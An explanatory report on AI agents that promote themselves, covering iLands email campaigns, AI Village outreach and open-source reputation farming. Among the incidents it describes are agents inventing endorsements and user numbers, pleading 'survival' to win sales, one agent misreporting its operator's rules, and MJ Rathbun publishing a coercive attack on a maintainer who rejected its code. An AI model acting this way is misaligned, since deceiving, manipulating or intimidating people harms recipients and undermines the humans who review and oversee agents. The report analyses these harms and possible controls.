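# AI agents that promote themselves: how autonomous marketing and reputation-building can deceive, and what can constrain it

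## What autonomous promotion is and why reputation matters

In September 2026 Ernie Smith, a freelance journalist who writes the newsletter Tedium, received an email from an AI agent named Leo Ashford. The email corrected a myth on Smith's website about how the web's "404" error got its name, then offered similar research for pay. According to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), over a dozen such pitches arrived within three days, at around $25 a job.

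An *agent* is software, built on a language model, that takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as email, a browser or a payment wallet. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that sets it running and could stop it. *Autonomous promotion* is marketing or reputation-building in which the agent chooses the audience, the message and the next step. With older marketing software, a person writes the message and picks the recipients. By contrast, after DB Pro, a database program, came up in an online discussion with more than a thousand comments, two agents found the mention, read the company's website, looked up an email address and wrote to the founder. One offered research on competitors, and the other criticised the pricing and offered help with marketing.

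### Three arrangements

The most familiar arrangement is an agent selling something for its operator. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent* describes Gaskell, an agent that pitched reporters a technology networking event that seven agents were organising under the supervision of three people. Gaskell did the job of a junior publicist, and any gains from the event went to the people behind it.

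An agent can also sell its own services or seek followers for its own account. Leo Ashford wrote from iLands, a platform whose agents look for paid work. Each step an agent takes there uses tokens, the units of text by which companies meter language models. According to *iLands launches* (2026), the launch statement from the platform's owner, PawLogic, an agent with no balance left goes dormant. Who gains from the sale is less clear than in Gaskell's case. PawLogic says the agent keeps the payment, while Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, points out that the people who set up the agents could in theory make money from them.

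In the third arrangement, the audience is other agents. iLands agents hire one another for parts of a job, and PawLogic expects an agent's earnings and reputation to widen or narrow the work it can get later. On Moltbook, an agent-only discussion forum that opened in January 2026, agents receive votes instead of wages. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that they posted more after a post had drawn many upvotes, and that their later posts drifted away from the character their profiles described. The risks also differ when the audience is other agents. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines deception between agents as feeding false inputs into the facts the target reasons from, and notes that this takes some skill at spotting what the target cannot check for itself.

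One agent can belong to all three arrangements at once. ColonistOne, for example, had the task of marketing its operator's website, which is a social network for agents, and it has its own name and public record to look after.

### What a reputation does

Someone who orders a research brief or a code review cannot judge the work until it arrives, and sometimes not even then. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) starts from this old problem in economics. Buyers who cannot see quality in advance rely on the seller's *track record*, the visible history of past work, ratings or payments, and they send more business to sellers with good records. A good record is therefore worth money, and economists use the term *reputational capital* for the future business it can be expected to bring. A seller who would lose that business by cheating has a reason to do today's job properly,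 even for a customer who will never return.

How much a buyer can learn from a seller's record depends on the number of ratings as well as their average. A five-star average is strong evidence if it comes from three thousand customers but weak if it comes from three. Both the average and the number of ratings are worth money, so sellers have a reason to fake both.

The mechanism also works only if losing a good name hurts whoever is behind it. A plumber with a ruined reputation cannot easily take on a new identity, but an agent, as Gatta and colleagues stress, may have no verified person or company behind its name, and whoever controls it can easily drop the name and register another. Two supports for reputation come up repeatedly in work on this problem. One is a *stake*, money that an agent deposits and loses if it is found to have cheated. The other is *principal binding*, a verifiable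 link between the agent's identity and a person or organisation who answers for it.

Promotion can legitimately help newcomers find their first customers. If buyers went by track records alone, no newcomer would ever get a first customer, because the record comes from customers. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou describes a pitch from an agent called Elif for a tool that scores pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. When asked how many customers the tool had, Elif answered zero and explained that it had launched a week earlier. Danjou learned of a relevant tool without having looked for one, and Elif got a hearing from somebody who understood the problem, despite having no record to show. Even Leo Ashford's unwelcome email offered a buyer something of value, since the correction was a free sample that Smith could check before paying anybody.

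Outreach that is useful to one reader is not necessarily useful when sent to thousands, though. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in about a week, most of them asking for money in some form. Honest new agents also have trouble establishing trust, because a blank record looks the same whether an agent is new or has just abandoned a bad reputation.

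### Deception, manipulation and false identities

Six terms cover most of the ways in which promotion goes wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief, by a false statement or by a misleading appearance | An agent offers several reporters the same "exclusive", as Gaskell did. |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, which can happen even when every statement is true | A sales agent notices that a customer buys more when upset, and sends its accurate price list on those evenings. |
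| Fake persona | An account that presents an invented person, or hides that it is run by an agent or by the party it praises | An agent recommends a pushchair as "Dana, mother of two". |
| Astroturfing | Coordinated messages that pass for spontaneous support from unconnected people | Thirty accounts under one agent's control praise the same app over a weekend. |
| Sybil attack | One party controlling many identities in order to gain influence meant for many separate parties | A seller's agent registers 200 buyer accounts and rates the seller with all of them. |
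| Whitewashing | Dropping a name with a bad record and starting again under a new one | After a run of one-star reviews, a translation agent closes its account and reopens the next day as a newcomer. |

Researchers distinguish deception from manipulation in different ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as any influence that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and treats deception, or causing false beliefs, as one way of doing so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Separating the two terms is useful for promotion because different checks catch them. A fact-checker can catch a false customer count, but not a truthful message timed to reach someone when they are vulnerable.

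The table's definition of deception also leaves out intention, which Akbulut and colleagues include in theirs. Whether a language model intends anything is disputed, and a customer has no way to settle it. It is much easier to establish whether the customer ended up believing something false.

Astroturfing and Sybil attacks often use the same accounts, but astroturfing aims to influence what readers think, while a Sybil attack aims to distort a count, such as a rating average, a vote or a popularity ranking. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports a likely example of one party behind several names. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments on Moltbook in the forum's early days, almost all of them on a single day and mostly under new posts, where an early comment would be prominent. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds.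 Li concludes that one person controlled all four. The timing supports this well, but the comments varied more in content than ordinary ones did, which Li concedes is evidence against it.

### Three cases near the line

Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that an iLands agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, an AI-generated portrait for US$20, and called the payment vital to its survival. Even if such an email openly stated that an AI wrote it, the word "survival" would still mislead. By PawLogic's own account, an agent that runs out of tokens goes dormant and keeps its history and holdings, so a reader who thinks it would die is mistaken. An accurate version ("without $20 I stop running until somebody pays") would remove the deception but not obviously the manipulation, because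 the plea gives Walsh no reason to want a portrait. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses emotional framing as its example of influence that can work apart from the merits of an argument. Appealing to pity seems defensible in an open request for a donation, as charities often make, because donors who know the facts and give anyway have acted on a reason. The same defence is weak for a sales pitch that uses pity in place of the quality of the goods.

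An agent might write under a human name and list twenty past jobs, all of them real. Every line would pass a fact-check, but the name would lead readers to believe that a person did the work. This is deception by appearance, and the account is a fake persona. It matters to a buyer even if the translation is good, because a human name suggests that there is somebody to complain to, with one reputation to lose. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, have written that people should certainly know whether they are communicating with a real person or a machine. An agent that doesn't mention it is a machine is harder to judge than one that invents a biography. Danjou learned that Elif was an agent only after replying, when Elif volunteered the fact and named its operator. By then Danjou had only written one email, but the delay would have been more serious if it had lasted until after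 a payment.

An agent that praises itself from a second account deceives its readers even if the praise is accurate, because the praise seems to come from somebody with nothing to gain, and readers give it weight for that reason. The same sentences under the agent's own name would be ordinary advertising. If the agent adds more accounts, the practice becomes astroturfing, and if a website counts their votes, it is also a Sybil attack.

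### Initiative and instruction

The remedy for the second account depends on whose idea it was. If the operator ordered it, the operator committed a familiar kind of fraud, and the remedy is to find and penalise them. If the operator asked only for more customers and the agent came up with the trick itself, then honest operators can run dishonest campaigns without knowing it, and the remedy has to address how developers train agents and what operators let them do unsupervised. Whose idea it was also affects how common the problem will become, since far more people will ask an agent for customers than for fraud.

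Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how often a model manipulates people with and without being told to. Their model, Gemini 3 Pro, talked with volunteers about public policies, with the hidden goal of winning them to one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make up false information. A second language model then checked each response for eight such techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses under the explicit instruction and in 8.8% with the goal alone. The explicit instruction made manipulation much more common, but 8.8% is still notable for a model told not to deceive anyone. The figures come from political conversations, so they are at best a rough guide to sales. The researchers also chose the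 hidden goal, so even in the second version the model was not acting entirely on its own initiative.

Most real cases fall somewhere between promotion the operator ordered and promotion the agent thought of itself. ColonistOne's operator, the British developer Jack Parnell, set it to market a website. Between June and September 2026 it sent 2,150 emails, nearly all to researchers, asking whether it had reinvented a result from their field. In Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, Parnell calls this "rather unexpected" but says he let it continue because he wanted the agent to have creative autonomy. AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, began by giving four agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. Willison, a programmer who looked into the project, found that it was the source of an unwanted thank-you email to the software pioneer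 Rob Pike. Some operators hardly watch their agents. According to Heute's *KI sorgt für Aufruhr bei 7.500 Forschern*, the agent Velvet Vale introduced itself as an AI on a mailing list of about 7,500 internet researchers, who had it removed within about an hour, and its operator said he had barely noticed its emails.

Outsiders see an agent's messages but not the files that set its character, rules and posting habits, which the operator holds. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that some operators may use these files to direct an agent closely while others leave it wide latitude. A harmful post therefore does not necessarily reflect any intent on the agent's part. After complaints about iLands emails, the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, told Sebo that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind them. Nobody outside the company can check that. Even if it is true,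 PawLogic designed a system in which agents must earn tokens or stop, and begging letters are a fairly predictable result. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Agenten* mentions one operator who did publish an agent's instructions, though anonymously, after the agent had insulted a programmer in a blog.

Li tried to get around the problem by looking at timing. Moltbook agents wake on a timer, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt one at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores 0.25. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

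However, an agent's posting schedule reveals little about who decided what it would post. An operator can write an advertisement into the configuration and leave the schedule alone, and the account will look autonomous. Li's main check on the method is also shaky. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login. Li found that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, as one would expect if people had to log their agents back in. But Li explains a surge of regular posters over the following days by saying that agents on timers needed no such help and came back before their operators did, which conflicts with the first explanation.

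Asking the agent is no better. When the Hindustan Times asked ColonistOne why its letters had stopped in early September, it replied that the logs from that week no longer existed and that its notes recorded neither a decision to stop nor an instruction from Parnell.

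## How an agent runs its own outreach campaign

ColonistOne's logs from September may be gone, but AI Village publishes its agents' activity online, so outsiders can follow an email from idea to delivery. On Christmas Day 2025, Sage gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness." Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the logs to trace how a Claude Opus 4.5 agent came to send Pike a thank-you email. That agent wasn't selling anything, but an agent with something to sell goes through much the same steps.

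### From a goal to a sent email

A language model does nothing between prompts, and it retains nothing from earlier sessions unless the surrounding software supplies it. An agent that runs a campaign therefore needs a scheduler to wake it and a memory file to carry notes between sessions. It also needs an email or social media account and a budget or wallet. In the Pike log, the first note, at 18:37 UTC, records that the agent had chosen Pike and found an email address. It found the address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. In the second session the agent got as far as the subject line, in the third it typed six paragraphs about Pike's career, and in the fourth it pressed send, six minutes after the first note. Each time, it relied on notes from the previous session, such as "Body NOT entered, Email NOT sent".

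After sending Pike a thank-you email, the agent confirmed that its Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59, then began looking for its next recipient. It had already thanked two other well-known programmers in the previous half-hour. It did not check whether Pike would want the email. When a goal is vague, the agent has to decide what counts as progress, and it can easily count sent emails.

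Agents used to struggle to find the right address. In an earlier AI Village campaign, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, they invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. This error kept many strangers from receiving the emails, but the later agent found Pike's correct address.

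Agents now read a recipient's public work and draft a message based on it, cheaply and often well. Jay's *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* reproduces both pitches sent to DB Pro. One agent, Razzlo, named six rival products and offered a sourced report on the field within 48 hours for a flat $20. The other quoted Jay's remark that two customers had dropped a competitor's product for DB Pro, pointed to the 40% discount on DB Pro's website, and asked whether the discount was a substitute for proper distribution. Jay found no fault with the first email's targeting but thought the second one's premise a little unfair, since a product can win customers and be on sale at the same time. The second email's facts were right, but it used them to lead the reader towards a doubtful conclusion that made a good reason to buy marketing help.

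Sending messages is harder for an agent that has to set up its own accounts. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from self-described agents (Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). The first was signed "Tenner", a Claude model that said it had a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to turn that into $10. By its account, no identity check stopped it in twenty hours, because simpler defences blocked it first. Captchas kept it off several social networks, GitHub refused connections from its data centre, and one forum deleted a post because the account was less than a week old. Payment services and freelance marketplaces were too slow, since they take about two days to release money. A job market built for AI agents let Tenner in immediately, but the only task it could finish in time required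 $13.27 up front for a $10.50 reward.

All of this comes from the email itself. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, Schneier answered "Possibly." The email also seems inconsistent with its delivery note. The text says that mail servers accepted six of Tenner's seven messages, but the note says that its server could not deliver to most mail providers and that another service had relayed the email.

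Running out of tokens can also end a campaign just as it starts to work. In February 2026, an agent called Aris emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin about whether it had an inner life. Shevlin replied, but *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Aris reached its token limit almost at once.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

When a reply arrives, the agent has to record it correctly, and the AI Village campaign went wrong at this step. The agents' goal at the time was to reduce global poverty. One of them, running on Claude Opus 4.1, had built a tool for checking which benefits a person qualifies for, and the Claude agents began promoting it to charities. Only Heifer International answered, and two of its employees each turned the tool down.

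The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal meant Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that the charity had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails, which variously said that Heifer found the tool valuable, that a senior director had tested it, or that the charity was deploying it globally. The Opus agent had correctly understood the refusal it received, and its memory file contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof, but it still repeated the claim.

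A false note in a shared memory is especially damaging because every later email can draw on it, but agents also invented claims when they had no such misunderstanding to build on. In a second campaign, for a daily puzzle game, most agents started out accurately. After roughly five to ten emails, they began inventing details such as user numbers, testimonials and teachers who used the game in class. Before one set of invented numbers, the model's visible reasoning contained only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

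Nobody had told the agents to make anything up, and Tekofsky found no reasoning in which a model stated an intention to lie. All seven emails that Gemini 2.5 Pro sent were truthful, but that is a small sample compared with the dozens that the Claude agents wrote. All of these models date from 2025, so the error rate is weak evidence about current ones. The episode does show that an agent can invent endorsements even when its operator is honest and the agent doesn't have to earn money to keep running.

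The last step in the cycle is to adjust, but most cold emails get no reply, so the agent has little to learn from. Operators can adjust too. After Pike's complaint, Sage told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and its co-creator Adam Binksmith conceded that it should probably have done so when they began writing to charities. Willison at first thought that taking away the agents' email accounts would work better than instructing them. However, an agent with a browser could register for another free webmail account.

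### iLands

iLands runs this cycle on a much larger scale. PawLogic opened the platform to the public on 27 July 2026. A user needs no programming skills to create an agent with a name, a portrait, a purpose and a personality. Inc. Russia, relaying a report in the journal *Nature*, explains that the agents run on models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and can save information about past work and swap notes with one another.

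By September the agents' emails were reaching journalists, lawyers and academics in large numbers. Sebo first noticed them on 9 September. He reported at least 30 in a public post, then roughly 40 to Koebler and, according to Mint, later more than 50 in one week. In October an account called favour_ilands, whose name suggests it belongs to an iLands agent or someone close to the platform, reviewed the coverage and confirmed the story but found that the number kept changing (favour_ilands (2026), in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*). The counts are consistent, since Sebo gave them at different times while emails were still arriving. Nearly all of the emails began by mentioning his research on AI consciousness, and some came within half an hour of each other.

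The agents often offered services that nobody would think of buying. Koebler and a colleague heard from one that described street-view images, another that found small mistakes in out-of-print maps, and a third that claimed to watch exposed surveillance cameras and write up what happened. Some agents used their lack of customers as the pitch, including one whose subject line read "Story tip: AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying".

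An agent named Yun made a similar but more emotional appeal. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes its email to the news site Futurism. Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. Its email to one publication had bounced, and it had not pitched to another because of a policy against AI-written submissions. "My service listing has zero orders in 26 days," it wrote, adding that its budget shrank with every action, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture appeared to show a child of about ten or twelve. Yun was open about being an AI, and its response to the submissions policy was fairly considerate, but its use of the picture and the word "survival" encouraged readers to think of a child in danger.

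Tang denied any platform directive, apologised to Sebo and added an unsubscribe option, which US spam law requires for commercial email anyway. Koebler confirmed that recipients could now block either one sender or all iLands email. In mid-September the company was still reviewing three further controls, which would prevent several agents from writing to the same person, limit how fast they send, and let people ask not to be contacted. It also pointed to spam filters, platform rules and the safeguards built into the underlying models. But its co-founder Lijin Chen told *Nature* that iLands could not guarantee to stop malicious conduct, particularly when users encouraged it. On 4 December the Dublin journalist Neylon (2026), in *Laoise*, was still writing about iLands agents that had tried to assign reporting tasks and lectured on ethics.

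The platform's most recent figures are from 23 October 2026, when iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* listed 77,508 active agents, all but 152 of them created on the platform. It also listed 5,210 agents that had used an outside social media account, always on X, to post, interact or edit a profile at least once. The second figure doesn't include email, the form of outreach that people complained about most.

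### What one sale pays for

Tokens are the iLands platform's own unit of account, and 1,000 of them buy about a dollar's worth of computing. Tang has said that new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and that the average agent spends about 230 a day, or 23 cents. Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026) reports that an agent called Lelo received 5,000 tokens and one called Kaja received 4,000. At the average rate, those grants would last about 22 and 17 days.

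| Source of tokens | Tokens | Approximate value | Days of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest starting grant | 3,000 | $3 | 13 |
| Kaja's grant | 4,000 | $4 | 17 |
| Lelo's grant | 5,000 | $5 | 22 |
| Largest starting grant | 10,000 | $10 | 43 |
| One $20 sale | 20,000 | $20 | 87 |

The last row assumes that the whole payment goes toward tokens and that the job itself costs almost nothing. Under those assumptions, a single customer is worth more than any starting grant.

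Suppose an agent spends its entire daily budget of 23 cents on five outreach emails. Each email costs 4.6 cents, so the agent breaks even if about one in 435 recipients buys a $20 job. It could improve its chances by writing a better pitch or by writing to more people. If each of the 435 recipients spends half a minute reading, together they spend more than three and a half hours, worth about $109 at $30 an hour. The five emails a day and the half-minute are guesses, but whatever the true figures, the recipients have no way to charge the agent for their time.

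Sales email has always left some of the work to the reader, and agents have removed the main limit on how much of it gets sent. As Jay points out, a message that mentioned your product, your prices and something you once wrote on a forum used to mean that somebody had spent a few minutes on you. The time this took limited how many such messages one person could send, and it gave the recipient a reason to read on. Now recipients can learn almost nothing from the same details about the effort behind an email, and they have to read further before they can tell that it isn't worth answering.

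Restraint by each agent does not solve this, because fifty polite emails from different agents still fill an inbox. Razzlo promised Jay "no follow-up spam", and many of the agents that wrote to Sebo may have written only once. The most helpful control would stop different agents from contacting the same person, and it has to come from the platform because no single agent can see what the others have sent. Jay suggests that an agent should email only people whom its owner would have contacted personally, which would restore some of the old limit.

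But the agents are under less pressure than their emails suggest. According to Inc. Russia, Tang told *Nature* that users still buy about 80% of the tokens. An agent with no customers can therefore carry on for as long as its owner is willing to pay. When Tang published the spending figures, only 173 of more than 27,000 agents had run out of tokens, but the platform was then at most about six weeks old, and many grants had not had time to expire.

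More agents may have run out of tokens since. The number of active agents rose to over 81,000 by 25 September and, according to Lider, to over 90,000 by mid-October, then fell to 77,508 on 23 October. Agents without tokens don't count as active, and many of those created in September would have been using up their grants around then. A change in how iLands counts agents could also explain the drop.

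Subsidies from owners let an agent keep sending emails long after a lack of buyers would have stopped a business that had to cover its costs. The budget also affects which model writes the emails. Lelo chose a cheap DeepSeek model, and Lider reports that iLands agents often do this to make their tokens last. The cheaper model further lowers the cost of each email.

### The agents that found customers

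A few agents have made sales, and the best-known is Pip. On 9 September Shevlin, who now works at Google DeepMind, posted on X about an email from an agent "about 12 days old" that was looking for freelance work to fund its token budget. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 1.19 million views. The post confirms that the agent contacted Shevlin but does not mention a purchase, which later press articles report. SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat* gives the price as $50 for a two-page text about Pip's life so far and how it saw itself. Diena.lt's *DI agentas savarankiškai kreipėsi į Kembridžo profesorių, ieškodamas mokamo darbo* also describes a two-page autobiography, and iLands lists a paid commission without giving the amount.

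Pip's email was like Yun's, except that Pip said it wanted small paid jobs rather than help, and that its tokens would last about two and a half months. At the average rate of spending, that would take about 17,000 tokens, more than the largest starting grant, so Pip was either spending unusually slowly or had received extra tokens.

Shevlin bought an account of being Pip, not the portraits, voice recordings or web research that Pip had advertised. The publicity around that first email led to a second sale when Bronsdon, who writes a newsletter about AI, saw Shevlin's thread, wrote to Pip and paid $8 for another piece about its "life". Another agent, Zack Addy, wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter publicly. iLands calls Zack the earliest agent in its records with verified earnings in dollars. These agents did well by reaching people who study AI and have large audiences,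 and few agents can repeat that before it stops being news.

AI Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the later agents were far more capable. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to people's waning excitement about following the agents, partly because people could no longer join the agents' chat and agents had become familiar.

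Some iLands agents have sold more ordinary work. Arden earned $25 for a researched history of the Hoosac Tunnel, and Kristie Hart won a contract to make a business easier to find locally. The contract was worth $105, enough to run an average agent for about 15 months. Both cases come from the company's own showcase of 20 agents, where $105 is the largest payment mentioned. The company was choosing its best stories from more than 77,000 agents, so it would presumably have included any larger sales. Another agent in the showcase, a songwriter called Rob, gave up cold outreach and opened a public shopfront that offers a free first verse and lets customers make the first contact.

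### What disclosure fixed

Most of the iLands emails made public by recipients stated that an AI had written them, often in the subject line or first sentence. Recipients valued this disclosure, which removed one kind of deception. Jay preferred the two pitches to an automated email made to look like a handwritten note. Being an AI was most of Pip's appeal, so disclosing it helped sell the work.

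Disclosing that the sender was an AI did not reduce the number of emails and did little to change their tone. TecnoAndroid's *iLands* describes an agent called Ren that wrote to people who run servers on the social network Mastodon. Ren said plainly that it was an AI, then presented itself as a newcomer only a few days old who wrote intimate pieces about real places. In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, the science writer Horgan (2026) complained of flattery from an agent called Wren that also identified itself as an AI. Admitting to being an AI can even make an emotional appeal more effective, because a reader who has just seen the sender be candid may be less guarded about the rest of the message.

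Recipients also don't learn who is responsible for the messages. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, received a request from an iLands agent for data on possibly fraudulent research papers. The agent identified itself as an AI and promised not to share the data. Barnett refused because the data were sensitive and he could not tell where they would end up or who would benefit. The email to Pike listed the sender as Claude Opus 4.5, the name of the model, and some people who saw it blamed Anthropic, which makes the model but had no part in the experiment. The operator's name would have been more useful to Pike than the model's.

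Tenner's email to Schneier raised a further problem, that an agent gains nothing from websites by being honest. Tenner listed three rules from its operator. It must not borrow the operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity checks, or claim to be human if somebody sincerely asked. Tenner said that it announced itself as an AI in the first line of everything it posted, and that websites turned it away just as they would a bot that didn't disclose this. If that is right, an agent trying to open accounts has no practical reason to declare itself, and only its instructions or training will make it do so. Tenner was more open than its operator required, but it misreported its instructions by describing this announcement as one of the three rules, when the rule it had listed was much narrower.

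## How agents build a track record and attack those who stand in the way: open-source software

A forum removed one of Tenner's posts because its account was less than a week old. In open-source software, anyone may read the code and propose changes, so a new account can start earning trust on its first day.

Many projects keep their code on the website GitHub, in public folders called repositories. A contributor copies the code, edits the copy and submits the edits as a pull request. A maintainer, who has authority over the project, then merges the change or closes the request, and the outcome stays visible on the contributor's profile. A merged change is a good credential because someone other than the contributor approved it. Customers and other maintainers can also inspect the work itself, which they cannot do with most testimonials.

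Most of the people who award these credentials are unpaid. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), volunteers maintain the vast majority of open-source software, and they were struggling to keep up with reports of security flaws even before agents began sending more. A maintainer with a long queue has good reason to look at a contributor's history before deciding how closely to read the code, so a good history becomes more useful to a contributor as maintainers get busier.

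### Kai Gritun

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database called PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent. The agent cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", free software that many people use to run agents on their own computers, and offered to work on PouchDB's open issues, starting small "to prove quality".

Lawson's employer, Socket, which sells security tools to developers, investigated the account. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the GitHub profile was created on 1 February and within days had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories. These led to 23 commits, or saved changes to code, across 22 projects. Socket's count includes forks, which are copies of a project that anyone can make and edit without permission, so maintainers may have accepted fewer than 23 changes.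 Some requests went to widely used software, including the development tool Nx and a kit for programmers from the internet company Cloudflare.

The GitHub profile did not identify Kai Gritun as an AI, and Lawson knew only because of the email. The agent also advertised paid help with setting up and maintaining OpenClaw, so its accepted changes to OpenClaw also promoted that service. CSO Online names no operator, and it is unclear whether the agent or a person thought of the plan.

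Socket calls this *reputation farming*, which means generating activity to look trustworthy. But it found nothing malicious in the code and acknowledged that open source "got improvements". Freelance programmers have long found clients by contributing to the software those clients use. Someone who needs help with OpenClaw has good reason to prefer a helper whose changes the project has accepted, and can inspect those changes before paying. On this view, Kai Gritun did useful work and cited it honestly, and differed from a human freelancer only in speed.

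Socket worries that an agent can gather trust quickly and convert it "into influence or revenue". A merged change is evidence that one piece of code was sound, but much weaker evidence of how the contributor would behave if a project later gave it more access. People have tended to infer good behavior from good code because a good record used to take years to build, and few people would spend years on one just to throw it away. An agent that builds its record in days has much less to lose. The pace was also hard to notice because the agent's 103 requests went to 95 repositories. Most maintainers saw just one modest change, and only somebody who opened the profile would have seen the other hundred or so.

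The record therefore seems good enough to justify hiring Kai Gritun to install OpenClaw, but not giving it control over a project. Kai Gritun disclosed that it was an AI when looking for work from Lawson, but not on the profile that maintainers would check before merging its code. That omission counts against the more generous view, because some projects restrict contributions from agents, and maintainers cannot apply the rule if they don't know that a contributor is an agent. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, has clear rules on disclosure and human oversight, but after an incident there involving an AI agent, LinuxSecurity pointed out that such policies cannot force anyone to be honest.

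### MJ Rathbun

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainers require a human who understands the change to take part in any new contribution. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster. The agent's mission, according to its profile, was to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request under this rule.

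Shambaugh had another reason besides the policy. He had written up the task as practice for new programmers, and had taken longer to describe and test the solution than he would have needed to make the change himself. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that maintainers put in this effort to teach people and draw them into the community, and that it is wasted on an agent that won't stay.

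The agent replied with a link to an article about Shambaugh on its own website and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026). The article, about 1,100 words long, claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent had gone through his past contributions to make him look like a hypocrite and searched the web for personal information about him. Shambaugh found that the article also presented invented details as fact. In a second article, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later apologised under the pull request and in a new post, but left the attack online and kept submitting changes to other projects.

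The agent was right that a fault in the code was not why Shambaugh closed the request, but it made up his motive. When the maintainers later discussed the change itself, they decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they would not have merged it anyway.

### Why attack a reviewer

Suppose a reader thinks that half of all proposed changes are sound, and that a fair reviewer rejects 20% of the sound ones and 90% of the rest. After a rejection, the reader should think there is about an 18% chance that the change was sound. If an article then persuades the reader that this reviewer rejects everything from an AI, the reader can learn nothing about the code from the rejection, and the estimate should return to 50%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how an agent can improve its standing by discrediting a critic, without improving its work or praising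 itself.

Unlike self-praise, an attack can also frighten the next reviewer. A volunteer who expects an angry article may accept a doubtful change to avoid one. Anthropic (2026) describes the article about Shambaugh as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision and treats the case as a warning sign about autonomous agents.

Matplotlib did not give in, but the article persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated, from impression rather than a count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its article rather than to his account or the full discussion. The pattern is plausible, since checking each claim takes far longer than reading it. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh worried that an employer's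 AI might one day find the agent's attack and report that he was prejudiced.

### What the operator said

Six days after the article appeared, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh published the operator's account. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and blog often about the work. The operator usually sent it only a few words at a time, and when it reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator typically answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After complaints began, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for those six days.

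The agent MJ Rathbun could edit the file that set its character. The file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to push back and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The file also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole", and it had no instruction to attack anyone. The operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added, so the agent may have written it.

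Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5%. He noted that the pull request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the long posts came too fast for a person to have researched and written them. The operator's own writing also looked different from the agent's, with spelling mistakes and a less uniform style. But the operator was anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours, and might have made up the file.

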